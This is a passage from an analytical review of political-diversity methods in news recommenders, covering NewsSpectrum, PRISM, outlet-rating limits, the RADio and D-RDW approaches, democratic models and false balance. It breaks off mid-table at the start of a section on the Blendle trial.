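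To test the system, Sun and colleagues built a corpus called NewsSpectrum from links posted on Reddit up to July 2022. They included only posts with at least ten upvotes, so the corpus reflects what Reddit users liked and may not be typical of each outlet's work. They gave every article its outlet's AllSides rating and drew 50,000 articles at random from each of the five classes: Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right. For calculations, they coded these classes as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The 250,000 articles come from 961 outlets and deal mainly with US politics.

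These numbers are coarser than the AllSides scores behind them, which run from −6 to 6, with Lean Left covering −2.99 to −1 and Lean Right covering 1 to 2.99. In NewsSpectrum, ten tariff articles from outlets that score −2 would each get −1, and an editorial from the Wall Street Journal's opinion section, which scores 1.85, would get 1. Replacing one of the ten articles with a Journal editorial would raise the list's spread from 0 to 0.40 on NewsSpectrum's scale and from 0 to 0.77 on the AllSides scale.

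NewsSpectrum also identifies outlets by web domain. AllSides rates the Journal's news and opinion pages separately, but both appear on the same site, so they presumably share one rating in the corpus.

### How the score for political spread behaves

Sun and colleagues measure the political diversity of a list S of k articles by the average difference in rating over all pairs:

$$\text{Diversity}(S) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\delta(p_i)-\delta(p_j)\right|$$

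Here δ(p) is the rating of the outlet that published article p. The researchers compared lists of ten from Greedy and DualGreedy with two benchmarks, a relevance-only search and a random selection from the whole corpus.

With all three encoders, relevance rose and spread fell as λ increased. At the higher values of λ, the diversified lists had more spread than the relevance-only lists and were about as relevant. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the figures. The spread axes run from about 1.2 to 1.6, so the possible improvement was modest, and even the relevance-only lists seem to have been fairly mixed. When both sides cover an event, relevance alone can bring in the other side. In one of the paper's two demonstrations, a reader who doubts a Breitbart report about Hillary Clinton's emails drags the slider towards relevance, and a report of the same event from left-leaning NBC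 News appears.

The paper treats random selection as the maximum possible diversity, which it isn't. Two articles drawn at random from five equally large classes differ by 1.6 on average. Many lists score higher:

| Ten articles | Spread |
|---|---|
| All Lean Left | 0 |
| Nine Lean Left, one Lean Right | 0.40 |
| Five Lean Left, five Lean Right | 1.11 |
| Five Left, five Center | 1.11 |
| Random selection from NewsSpectrum (average) | 1.60 |
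| Two from each of the five classes | 1.78 |
| Five Left, five Right | 2.22 |

The measure gives its highest score to a list with no centrist sources, so a system that maximized it would fill the page with outlets from the two ends of the scale. Few people would choose such a list to represent political opinion. The measure also gives the same score to a list that runs from Left to Center as to one that balances Lean Left against Lean Right. Unlike rank-aware measures, it ignores order, so five right-leaning articles count as much at the bottom of the list as at the top.

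A more serious problem for DiversiNews is that a list can gain spread by drifting off topic. Ten tariff articles from Lean Left outlets have a spread of 0. If two of them are replaced with articles on any subject, drawn at random from NewsSpectrum, the spread rises to 0.53 on average, which is more than the 0.40 gained by adding the Journal's editorial. Lowering λ gives the query less weight, so some of the extra spread at low λ could come from off-topic articles. The list's average relevance also falls, but average relevance and average spread can't show whether the articles that added political spread were still on topic.

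Later work from the same university gives some reason to worry. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Bigger Picture*, tested several retrieval methods, including the diversified search used in DiversiNews, on paragraphs from local news reports. They measured content rather than politics, but one of their measures has the same pairwise form. They also grouped sentences with similar meanings into clusters and counted how many of an event's clusters each list covered. For the top five paragraphs, the results were:

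| Method | Relevant paragraphs | Average pairwise distance (×100) | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 97.5% | 17.0 | 34.2% |
| MMR | 93.0% | 29.8 | 41.3% |
| Diversified inner-product search | 83.7% | 33.4 | 32.7% |

The diversified search nearly doubled the pairwise distance but covered slightly less of the event than the relevance-only search, and about one in six of its paragraphs was irrelevant. On a second collection, of global news, it lost less relevance but again covered no more than the relevance-only search. A higher pairwise distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader learns about more sides of a story.

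### The five tariff articles, with politics added

The five articles about tariffs show how a text-based penalty can even reduce political spread. Suppose their outlets have these ratings, which, like the other scores, are invented:

| Article | Subject | Relevance | Outlet rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Costs to carmakers | 0.90 | −1 |
| B | Costs to carmakers | 0.88 | +1 |
| C | Grocery prices | 0.80 | −1 |
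| D | The trade treaty | 0.70 | −1 |
| E | A border town | 0.40 | 0 |

With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, Greedy chose A, D and E, leaving out the only article from a right-leaning outlet. The three chosen articles have a spread of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 and a mean relevance of 0.67.

If the diversity term now uses political similarity, defined as 1 − |difference in rating|/2, A and B have a similarity of 0 because their ratings differ by 2, and A and C have a similarity of 1 because their ratings are the same. Greedy still starts with A. In the second round, adding B raises the score by its full relevance, 0.88/6. The gains for C, D and E are (0.80 − 1)/6, (0.70 − 1)/6 and (0.40 − 0.50)/6, all below zero, so Greedy picks B. In the third round, every remaining article would lower the score, but Greedy must fill the third place, so it takes C, which lowers the score least.

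| Selection | List | Spread | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | A, B, C | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Greedy with text similarity | A, D, E | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Greedy with political similarity | A, B, C | 1.33 | 0.86 |

Diversifying by text halved the political spread and reduced relevance, while diversifying by politics produced the same list as ranking by relevance alone. When ratings run from −2 to 2, the difference between them should be divided by 4 to keep every similarity between 0 and 1. Making that change returns the same list here.

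The example shows a possible outcome but doesn't establish how common it is. In the DiversiNews tests, penalizing text similarity raised the spread on average, so other cases must have outweighed those like this one.

Dropping B also may not have been a mistake. A and B have a text similarity of 0.95 and may be lightly edited copies of one agency report. If so, a reader of both would learn nothing new from the second, even though the outlet ratings make them look like opposites. Rated on its own text, B might also get −1, and the spread of A, B and C would then fall from 1.33 to 0. B's political value depends on the few words that differ from A, and neither the text embedding nor the outlet rating measures those differences well.

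### How PRISM represents politics

*KALEIDO*, a poster by Tung, Sun and colleagues in the Singapore group about a later system, lists a lack of "political awareness" among the faults of DiversiNews. Members of the group introduced PRISM in 2025 to supply this. It turns an article into a second embedding that represents only the article's politics, with one entry for each of many disputed topics.

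PRISM first looks for controversial topics. It clusters a large set of articles by subject and checks how widely the political ratings vary within each cluster. A subject covered by outlets from across the spectrum is a candidate. This is a rough test because it shows only that both sides write about a subject, and outlets of every leaning also cover hurricanes.

Each topic then gets two short descriptions, called indicators, one for how the left tends to treat it and one for how the right does. For protests by American football players during the national anthem, the left indicator includes free speech and a stand against social injustice, while the right indicator includes traditional values and disrespect for the flag and the military.

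The next step uses a cross-encoder, a model that takes two texts together and returns a single score. (The encoders in DiversiNews process each text separately.) PRISM's developers trained it to score how well an article matches an indicator, and to give zero to both indicators if the article has nothing to do with the topic. For a new article, PRISM picks the most relevant topics and computes

$$e_i = s_i^{\,r} - s_i^{\,l}$$

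for each topic i, where s<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup> is the article's score against the right indicator and s<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup> its score against the left one. All other entries are zero. In the developers' tests, accuracy peaked with about 1,000 clusters and stopped improving once PRISM used nine topics per article. Nine topics require 18 passes through the cross-encoder for every article, so PRISM is slower than an ordinary embedding model.

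The developers illustrate the result with three articles on the anthem protests. A left-leaning article scored −0.81 on that topic and a right-leaning one scored 0.79. An article from a centrist outlet, about former President Carter's preference that players stand, scored 0. Because every entry belongs to a named topic, a reader can see why the system scores two articles as politically different, which the entries of a text embedding don't show.

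For retrieval, PRISM's developers kept AnglE to measure relevance and used the new embeddings only to measure how politically similar the listed articles are. Huang and colleagues had criticized this use of two sets of vectors in film recommendation.

The three articles also show how such a penalty could work. If political similarity is the plain inner product, the left- and right-leaning articles have a similarity of −0.81 × 0.79 = −0.64 on the anthem topic. Two articles like the left-leaning one would have a similarity of 0.66, and articles on unrelated topics would have about 0. The search would then favor adding an opposing article on the same topic over changing the subject, which is a clear improvement on the text-based penalty. But the designer should first rescale the negative similarities, as with ordinary text embeddings. The penalty also can't distinguish a neutral article about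 the protests from an article on an unrelated topic, because both have a similarity of about 0, so only the relevance score can keep the unrelated one out.

### PRISM's results

The developers first tested whether a standard classifier could predict an outlet's political leaning from the embedding of one of its articles. They compared PRISM with several other models, including POLITICS, a language model another team had trained for political news. The second corpus, BigNews, has 3.6 million articles from 13 outlets.

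| Embedding | Accuracy on NewsSpectrum | Accuracy on BigNews |
|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 48.4% | 69.0% |
| POLITICS | 51.3% | 85.7% |
| PRISM | 86.1% | 73.5% |

POLITICS did better than PRISM on BigNews, but its training data had included the BigNews test articles. On NewsSpectrum, which POLITICS had not been trained on, PRISM was almost 35 percentage points ahead. DiversiNews relied on encoders like AnglE to detect political perspective, and AnglE's results show that such encoders detect some of it, but far less than a model trained for the purpose.

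In the retrieval test, the developers plotted relevance against political spread for each model. On both corpora, PRISM's lists had more spread than the other models' lists at the same level of relevance, and vice versa. The differences can't have been very large, since the plotted spread on NewsSpectrum runs only from 1.35 to 1.75.

This test is partly circular. PRISM's training and the spread measure both use outlet ratings, so a model that only recognized the outlet would do very well. Such a model would also be unnecessary, because a system that already has AllSides ratings for its outlets can put them straight into the diversity term, as in the five-article example. PRISM could be more useful for outlets that nobody has rated, or for telling apart two articles from the same outlet. The test can't measure either use, because it covers familiar outlets and treats their ratings as the right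 answers.

### What models learn from outlet ratings

*Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* provides direct evidence that models trained this way learn to recognize outlets. Chun, Choi and Kwon trained six models to predict political leaning from 27,327 articles labelled by outlet, then froze each model and trained only a new final layer to name the outlet. The most accurate model, RoBERTa, predicted the leaning correctly for 87% of articles and, with its new layer, the outlet for 78%.

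Some of the clues were trivial. Articles from Politico often contained the sentence "You can unsubscribe at any time", and Fox News often used double dashes. Adding one such sentence to the start of an article from an outlet with a different leaning often changed the prediction. The most effective sentences changed BERT's prediction in 62% of cases on average. The researchers also built models designed to ignore such clues, and accuracy fell from around 80% to between 63% and 68%. The lower figures may somewhat understate how well these models detect political leaning, because an outlet's characteristic phrases can be political too.

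Chun and colleagues did not test PRISM. Its indicators might make it harder for the model to rely on an outlet's habits, since the model has to match each article to a statement about a topic. But the cross-encoder processes all of the article's text, including any newsletter advertisement, and could learn to favour the right-leaning indicator whenever a typical Fox News phrase appears. PRISM's developers trained and tested it on different articles. A stricter test would also use different outlets, so that recognizing an outlet would not help the model.

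High accuracy against outlet ratings might itself be a warning sign, because articles often depart from their outlet's usual slant. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on experts' ratings of 3,033 articles and used it to score about a million articles that some 100 US outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets and 30% was between them. In such data, the correlation between an article's slant and its outlet's average is about 0.55, the square root of 0.30. A model that judged each article perfectly on its content would therefore often be marked wrong in a test based on outlet ratings.

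The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' ratings of articles it hadn't seen, and its errors would add to the apparent variation within outlets. NewsSpectrum takes equal numbers of articles from all five classes, which gives differences between outlets more weight than they would have in a typical day's news. Even so, with this much variation, two articles with the same outlet rating can have quite different politics.

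In the DiversiNews paper's second demonstration, a reader opens a Salon article that criticizes the Trump White House for trying to discredit Anthony Fauci, and the system offers an article from the right-leaning Washington Examiner about Fauci's emails. Sun and colleagues describe the Examiner article as fairly neutral, with both criticism and defence of Fauci, but it still counts as right-leaning in the spread score.

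### Ratings that change

Outlet ratings also change over time, which a corpus with fixed labels does not capture. AllSides moved the Associated Press, whose reports appear on many sites, from Lean Left (−1.3) to Left (−3.1) after a survey in October 2024. AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that the agency returned to Lean Left in May 2026, when its score moved from −3.02 to −2.93. On NewsSpectrum's scale, that 0.09-point change would be a whole point, from −2 to −1.

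A larger change affected The Bulwark, a site founded by anti-Trump conservatives. AllSides (2026) moved it from Lean Right to Left after six reviewers assessed 15 headlines and seven full articles. The reviewers noted that bias varied from article to article. Suppose a list contains The Bulwark and nine outlets rated Lean Left. With the same articles, the list's spread is 0.40 under The Bulwark's old rating and 0.20 under its new one. Under the old rating, The Bulwark would also have counted as the list's only right-leaning outlet.

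AllSides acknowledges these limits, writing that there is no "accurate" measure of media bias because bias is subjective. It rates the New York Times opinion section Left even though some columnists are conservative, partly because the editorial board determines about 60% of the rating. AllSides (2023) also warns that its ratings reflect only perspective, not accuracy or credibility. A system that selects for spread alone could therefore replace a careful article with a false one and score better.

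Outlet ratings still work reasonably well for describing a large number of articles. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores by outlet, the averages had a correlation of 0.87 with an established measure of outlet slant. But a list of ten articles is too short for the exceptions to average out. AllSides nevertheless applies outlet ratings to single articles in its audits of news aggregators. In its *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025), every article from the Journal's news pages counts as Center, whatever it contains.

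It is now practical to label individual articles instead of outlets. According to *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), the Pennsylvania project labels hundreds of articles a day, and single sentences within them. These labels have their own errors, but they would allow a fairer test of PRISM, because it could get credit for detecting articles that depart from their outlet's usual political leaning.

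### Topics, sentences and simulated readers

PRISM's developers acknowledge that its topics may mix subject with stance. Articles about voting laws might split into one cluster about voter suppression, written mostly by left-leaning outlets, and another about election fraud, written mostly by right-leaning ones. Two articles on opposite sides of the same dispute would then have their main scores in different entries, so their political similarity would be close to 0 when it should be negative. PRISM also treats topics as independent, although someone's views on gun control are a good predictor of their views on abortion. The developers tested it only on English-language news from American outlets.

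KALEIDO, the later system, combines PRISM with the diversified search and a third method that works on sentences. It takes articles from GDELT, which monitors news worldwide in 152 languages and updates every 15 minutes. Tung and colleagues call KALEIDO's diversification politically aware, but the poster gives no results. PRISM's topics and indicators come from American politics, so it's unclear what they would contribute to a list of articles about an election in another country, such as Indonesia.

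Tang and colleagues developed the sentence-based method. It retrieves the 100 most relevant paragraphs about an event, clusters their sentences by meaning, and repeatedly adds the paragraph that covers the most clusters not yet on the list. A refined version gives more weight to relevant clusters and paragraphs. On the local news collection, this version covered 62.2% of the clusters with five paragraphs, almost twice as many as the relevance-only search, and 92.4% of its paragraphs were relevant. The comparison favours the sentence-based method because it selects paragraphs by the same kind of clusters that the researchers use to score them.

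The method is good at avoiding repetition, but its "perspectives" are often just facts. In an example about a delayed flight, one cluster of sentences is about the airline handing out water and bread, and another is about passengers boarding at 2.30 in the morning. Covering both gives a fuller account of the night but doesn't add a second opinion about it. For a political dispute, a system would still need PRISM or something like it.

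Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), a group in Toronto, try to represent the politics of readers as well as articles. In *Constructing Political Coordinates*, they argue that a recommender should represent a person's leaning separately for each topic, because many people are conservative on some issues and liberal on others. They aim for "pointed diversity", which means recommending articles that differ in bias from what the person has already read on the same topic, rather than adding diversity by changing the topic.

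Earl and colleagues' system splits each article's embedding into two halves and trains one to predict political bias and the other to be useless for predicting it. Earlier systems discarded the biased half and based their recommendations on the neutral one. This system uses the biased half to place each reader on a political map, according to their distance from nine typical readers, such as a "solid liberal" or a "core conservative". It then recommends articles read by people far from that reader on the map. In tests, this gave more targeted diversity than standard methods that recommend what similar readers liked.

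The bias labels again came from AllSides ratings of outlets. The readers were simulated, each as a table of probabilities based on a Pew survey of American opinion. A simulated solid liberal might have a 94% chance of engaging with a very liberal article on abortion and a 10% chance with a very conservative one. The simulation is based on the assumption that people's opinions determine what they read, so it can't show whether real readers would open the opposing articles or how they would react.

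The published tests of DiversiNews and PRISM don't involve readers. The DiversiNews demonstrations use two imaginary people, who adjust a slider to check a story or find another view. Real readers might leave the slider alone or set it to relevance only, and the political ratings beside each headline might help some of them avoid articles from the other side.

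## Re-ranking towards a chosen mix of viewpoints

Maximizing pairwise spread, the measure used in the DiversiNews and PRISM tests, tends to fill lists with outlets from the two ends of the political scale. The alternative is to choose a target mix, the share of the list each viewpoint should have, and then select and order articles to come close to it. If the target is 20% for each of the five AllSides classes, the best list of ten has two articles from each class, and a list of five Left and five Right articles is far from the target.

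*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) asks how much diversity is "enough". A target mix gives a definite answer, but someone has to choose and defend the target.

### Position in the list

Readers give most of their attention to the top few results. A common approximation weights each result by 1/log<sub>2</sub>(rank + 1), so first place counts 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Suppose a list has five left-leaning and five right-leaning articles. The left-leaning articles get about 65% of the total weight if they all come first, and about 55% if the two sides alternate, starting with the left. Pairwise spread is the same for both orderings.

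Alternating left- and right-leaning articles doesn't produce an even split because first place is weighted so heavily. With a left-leaning article at the top, the left's share drops to about 50% if its other four articles are at ranks 6, 7, 9 and 10. But someone who reads only the first five results would then see one left-leaning article and four right-leaning ones.

Draws and colleagues measure this kind of imbalance with ranking-fairness metrics, which other researchers developed for questions such as whether gender affects the ranking of job candidates. A ranking has statistical parity if an article's viewpoint has no influence on its position. Outsiders usually can't inspect the algorithm, so the metrics check whether each top portion of the list has the same mix as the whole list. The simplest metric, normalized discounted difference, treats one viewpoint as protected:

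$$\text{nDD} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|p_i-p_N\right|}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the protected viewpoint's share of the top i results, and p<sub>N</sub> is its share of all N results. Z is the sum's value for the most unfair order, so that order scores 1.

When the right is the protected viewpoint, putting all the left-leaning articles first scores 1, and alternating left and right scores 0.39. No order of these ten articles scores lower, because the first result always belongs to one side and an odd number of results can't divide evenly. Scores for short lists should therefore be compared with the lowest possible score instead of 0.

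Draws and colleagues tested the metrics on simulated rankings of 700 items, with 1,000 rankings for each level of bias. Unbiased rankings had an average nDD of about 0.08. nDD detected mild bias well but was less sensitive to bias against a minority viewpoint. When only 180 of the 700 items expressed the protected viewpoint, the most extreme bias in its favour scored 1, while the most extreme bias against it scored about 0.55. This is a drawback because people would probably use the metric mainly to catch systems that rank minority views too low.

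The metric also takes its target from the list itself, so it can detect that a viewpoint ranks too low but not that one is missing. If all ten tariff articles oppose the tariffs, every top portion matches the whole list, and the metric measures no unfairness.

### RADio and targets from outside the list

RADio, a set of metrics from 2022, can compare a list with any target. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, a doctoral thesis by one of its developers, sets out the method. The first step is to calculate each viewpoint's share of the list, weighted by rank:

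$$Q^*(x)=\frac{\sum_{i \in x} w_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

The numerator adds up the weights of the articles with viewpoint x. The second step compares these shares with the target shares, P:

$$D(P,Q^*)=\sum_x Q^*(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q^*(x)}\right),\qquad f(t)=\tfrac12\left[(t+1)\log_2\frac{2}{t+1}+t\log_2 t\right]$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. RADio reports its square root, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no viewpoint in common.

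News readers look at only a few of the available articles, so the developers chose the weight 1/rank, which falls faster than the logarithmic one. It raises the left's share to 78% when all the left's articles come first, and to 61% when the two sides alternate. The choice of weights rests on an assumption about readers and can matter as much as the choice of articles.

| Ten results | Pairwise spread (ratings −1 and 1) | nDD | RADio distance from an equal mix |
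|---|---|---|---|
| Five left, then five right | 1.11 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Alternating, left first | 1.11 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| All left | 0 | undefined | 0.56 |

RADio uses the same formula for several metrics. Representation compares the viewpoints in a list with a target, Calibration compares a list with the reader's history, and Fragmentation compares the lists of different readers. The categories need not be political leanings; *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), for example, applies RADio to frames. It switches off the rank weights because it uses RADio to choose candidates, which a later step ranks.

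One weakness is that the formula treats all categories as equally different. Where the target calls for a centre-left article, a far-left one gives the same score as a far-right one. Vrijenhoek also warns that RADio can't detect a skewed target. If the target is the mix in the available articles, and those all lean one way, a one-sided list gets a perfect score. A remedy suggested in the thesis is to take targets from outside, for instance from competitors' output or the distribution of parties in government.

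Scoring each list separately can also be too strict, because a list of ten doesn't have room for every small viewpoint, while a month of lists does. Vrijenhoek tried scoring readers' lists cumulatively, using article topics instead of viewpoints, and the distance from the target fell over time.

### D-RDW, step by step

RADio measures the distance from a target but doesn't build lists. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, describe a recommender that does, and test it on data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. It works as follows:

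1. It builds a network that links each reader to the articles they clicked. If nobody has clicked an article yet, the system links it to everyone who read any of the three articles with the most similar text.
2. From a given reader, it takes three random hops: to an article the reader clicked, to someone else who clicked it, and to another article that this second person clicked. The more likely the walk is to end at an article, the higher that article's relevance score. The system drops articles the reader has already seen.
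3. It selects the 20 articles with the highest total score that fit the target mix exactly.
4. If no 20 articles fit, it finds the largest smaller set with the right proportions and fills the remaining places at random.
5. It puts the chosen articles in order, for example by relevance score.

The third step is an integer programming problem. Each article i gets a value x<sub>i</sub> of 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and the system solves

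$$\max \sum_i c_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i = 20,\quad \sum_{i \in g} x_i = n_g \text{ for every group } g$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the relevance score and n<sub>g</sub> is the number of places for group g. Editors can replace the relevance score with something else, such as how recent the article is.

Li and colleagues set targets for the sentiment of articles and for the political parties they mention. The party targets differ greatly from what Ekstra Bladet publishes:

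| Parties mentioned | Target share | Places out of 20 | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | 15% | 3 | 2.66% |
| Opposition only | 15% | 3 | 0.88% |
| Government and opposition | 15% | 3 | 0.41% |
| Independent or foreign | 15% | 3 | 16.96% |
| None | 40% | 8 | 79.09% |

The system chose from just over 4,400 articles. If these had the same mix as the dataset, only about 18 mentioned both government and opposition, and each of the 15,339 readers needed three such articles.

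D-RDW met its party target, as did two re-rankers that Li and colleagues applied to the scores of neural recommenders. One of them, greedy KL, adds whichever article brings the list's mix closest to the target, and the other, PM-2, takes its method from elections. Re-ranking was therefore enough to produce the mix, at least when the re-rankers could draw on the whole collection. D-RDW's clearest advantage was its low energy use. Building the network took 2.8 watt-seconds, while training a neural model took between 327 and 523. Different readers' lists also had more news stories in common under D-RDW, with a Fragmentation score of 0.39 against about 0.6 for the neural models. The quotas don't explain this, because the re-ranked lists had the same quotas and also scored about 0.6.

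The results don't show how much re-ranking towards the target mix reduced relevance. Li and colleagues report that D-RDW predicted clicks about as well as the neural models, which in this test was only slightly better than guessing. But they measured this using the random-walk scores, before applying the quotas.

Their use of RADio also has a problem. They measure the distance between each list and the available articles, and give 1 as the ideal value for Representation, on the grounds that the available articles are so unbalanced. But a list with exactly the target shares would be only about 0.45 away from the party mix in the dataset, before weighting by rank, so a score closer to 1 could mean that the list had overshot its target. It would be simpler to measure the distance from the target itself, with 0 as the ideal.

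The quotas also fix the number of articles in each group but not their positions. Under the logarithmic weights, three opposition articles get 30% of the attention if they are in the top three places and 10% if they are in the bottom three, although their quota is 15%. Mentioning a party is also a crude substitute for expressing its viewpoint, because an article that ridicules the opposition counts towards the opposition's quota.

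*Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that includes D-RDW, the re-rankers and the RADio metrics. The toolkit finds the names of politicians and parties in articles, and newsrooms can set their own targets, such as 50 mentions each for two parties. Users have to specify which parties are in government, so they would need to update the labels after a change of government.

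### A different mix for each reader

D-RDW uses the same target mix for everyone, while Earl and colleagues adapt the mix to each person's history. Their system places readers on a political map by their distance from nine typical readers. For each person, it finds the eight readers whose positions on the map are most opposed to that person's, adds readers similar to those eight, and recommends ten articles that this group liked.

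To judge the results, they compare the outlet ratings in a reader's history with those in the recommendations, separately for each topic. They use the Wasserstein distance:

$$WD=\sum_{b=-2}^{2}\left|F_u(b)-F_r(b)\right|$$

F<sub>u</sub>(b) is the share of the reader's past articles rated b or lower, and F<sub>r</sub>(b) is the same share for the recommendations. The result is the average number of points the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the reader's past articles are split equally between −2 and −1, recommendations split equally between −1 and 0 are 1 point away, and recommendations split equally between 0 and 1 are 2 points away. Unlike RADio's formula, this one depends on how far apart two ratings are.

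Earl and colleagues argue that the ideal distance is between 1.5 and 2. They say that a distance of 1 or less mostly leaves readers on their own side, while one well above 2 means showing them only the most extreme articles from the other side. The system doesn't enforce this range, but its average fell within it in a test with 1,000 simulated readers:

| Simulated readers | Distance, standard method | Distance, political map | Click rate, standard method | Click rate, political map |
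|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid liberals | 0.81 | 1.68 | 74% | 40% |
| Core conservatives | 0.82 | 1.83 | 77% | 37% |
| Devout and diverse | 1.42 | 1.65 | 42% | 33% |
| All nine types | 1.00 | 1.64 | 64% | 41% |

The standard method recommends what readers with similar tastes liked. Earl and colleagues count the lower click rate as a success, since it shows that the system found articles these readers would not usually choose, though a publisher would probably see it as a drawback. The standard deviation of the distance was 0.65, so many readers must have fallen outside the ideal range.

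The map did help avoid extremes. When the researchers instead identified opposing readers by comparing which articles people had rated highly, all 107 technology recommendations for core conservatives came from outlets rated −2. With the map, the average outlet rating was −0.91.

The ideal range makes less sense for centrists. If someone has read only articles rated 0, a distance of 1.5 requires at least half of the recommendations to come from outlets rated −2 or 2. A sensible target for a committed partisan would give a moderate reader mostly partisan articles. A target that depends on the reader's history probably needs a range that varies by reader.

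### Four models of democracy

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, derives several types of recommender from theories of democracy. Vrijenhoek's thesis turns four of these theories into targets for the metrics. Suppose 80% of the available articles oppose the tariffs and 20% support them. The models would then fill a list of ten quite differently:

| Model | Purpose of the recommender | Viewpoint mix | Oppose / support |
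|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people follow their own interests | No set target | Depends on the reader |
| Participatory | Equip people to play an active part in society | In proportion to each view's prevalence | 8 / 2 |
| Deliberative | Let people compare opposing arguments | Equal | 5 / 5 |
| Critical | Give a platform to views that usually go unheard | The reverse of prevalence | 2 / 8 |

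A participatory recommender shows everyone the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles, and matches the articles' complexity to the reader. A deliberative one gives priority to articles with a neutral tone, while a critical one includes angry articles and prominently features people from marginalized groups. Under the liberal model, a reader may read mainly about celebrities and cats, provided they chose this and still hear about major events such as elections.

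Li and colleagues describe D-RDW as deliberative. The political map is harder to classify. It shows people opposing views, as the deliberative model requires, but readers with different histories get different mixes, which need not contain equal shares of each view.

Vrijenhoek argues that none of the four models is inherently better and that each news organization should choose the one that suits its mission. Most current recommenders already follow the liberal model, though not by design. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticizes research on news recommenders for relying too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and neglecting agonism, a strand of democratic theory that, broadly, values open political conflict over consensus.

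Publishers who choose their own target can pick one that their existing system already meets. In the thesis, Vrijenhoek acknowledges this risk of "ethics-washing" but argues that defining a metric forces an organization to state exactly what it values and how it measures it, which outsiders can then criticize. That seems right only if the organization publishes the definition. In Vrijenhoek's workshops at Ekstra Bladet, staff mostly stuck to familiar aims such as relevance and a range of topics, and many found the divergence metrics hard to interpret.

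### Equal or proportional shares

The case for equal shares is that people making up their minds need the arguments on each side, and the eighth article against tariffs probably adds little to the first seven. The case for proportional shares is that readers also draw conclusions from the mix itself, and someone who sees five articles on each side may conclude that opinion is evenly divided when it isn't.

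Designers who use proportional shares must decide what the shares should be proportional to. The mix of published articles is the easiest to measure, but it reflects what outlets choose to print, and a group could increase its share by publishing more. Opinion polls and seats in parliament are harder to manipulate this way, though seats are a poor measure of opinion on issues that divide parties internally. Proportionality also tends to preserve the existing balance of opinion, which is the main objection to it under the critical model.

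If every category of opinion gets an equal share of the list, the balance between sides depends on how the designer defines the categories. With two categories, for and against the tariffs, each side gets half the list. If the designer splits the opponents into those worried about prices and those worried about treaty obligations, each of the three groups gets a third, so opponents get two-thirds.

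This problem is worse in countries with many parties. Danish voters elected twelve parties to parliament in 2022, not counting the seats for Greenland and the Faroe Islands, so a list of ten articles can't include one for each. D-RDW avoids this by grouping parties into government and opposition. But when Li and colleagues published their work, Denmark had a centrist coalition government with opposition parties to its left and right, so all three opposition articles on a list could have come from the same side.

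Proportional shares work better with many parties, especially over several lists. A party with 5% of the seats is due half an article in a list of ten, or five articles over ten such lists. A reader of a single list may still see nothing from that party. For a two-sided policy dispute like the tariffs, equal shares seem the better default, provided the system also shows readers how common each position is. For party politics in a country like Denmark, proportional shares over time are more practical.

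### False balance on settled facts

Giving each viewpoint an equal share of the results can mislead people about questions of fact. Very large studies of children have found no link between vaccines and autism. If a search engine gave half of its results to articles claiming a link, readers would see a scientific dispute that doesn't exist. This false-balance objection applies directly to systems that retrieve fixed numbers of documents for and against a claim.

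The critical model would do even worse if a designer applied it mechanically. If 95% of the available articles correctly said that there is no link, reversing the shares would give 95% of the list to the false claim. Vrijenhoek's thesis says that critical recommenders should not promote conspiracy theories, but the formula can't enforce this because it doesn't account for whether an article is true. Proportional shares do better here only if most of the available articles are accurate.

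One reply is to use target mixes only for disagreements about values and policy, and to check factual claims separately. Whether the US should impose tariffs on Canada is a policy question, so both sides belong on the list. But American importers do pay the tariffs to US customs, and an article that denies this fact shouldn't get a place for the sake of balance. Articles often contain both kinds of claim, however, so a system would have to label individual claims as well as whole articles.

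Another reply is to base the mix for factual questions on the weight of evidence, for example by matching how opinion is divided among relevant experts. This works well when experts overwhelmingly agree. It is less useful for new questions, where there may be little evidence and few experts, and where a minority of those experts sometimes turns out to be right.

The objection can also apply to quotas for parties. They don't require any particular claim to appear, but if a party campaigns on a false claim, its quota can still bring that claim into the list.

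These replies are enough to justify equal shares for policy disputes, but not for every query. They also require someone to decide which questions are settled, and that decision can become a political dispute. A newsroom can leave it to its editors, who already make such judgements. A search engine handles too many queries for editors to judge, so it would need an automatic classifier, whose mistakes would determine which false claims got equal space.

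## Trials of varied recommendations with news readers

Tests on stored articles, like those of PRISM and D-RDW, can't show how often readers skip articles they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Several research teams have therefore tried varied lists on real people, in trials lasting from a single sitting to five weeks.

### How the Blendle trial turned frames into a ranking rule

Mulder and colleagues ran one of the largest trials on Blendle, a Dutch service that gathers articles from many publishers. They wanted to recommend opinion pieces with different frames, in Entman's sense of a problem, its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. Software therefore had to find these four parts. Three experts in journalism and media marked up an opinion piece about Dutch farmers' protests, and all three relied on the article's structure. The problem comes in the title and opening, the causes and the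 writer's judgement of them come in the middle, and the remedy comes at the end. The software looks in the same places:

| Part of the frame | Where the software looks | What makes two articles differ |
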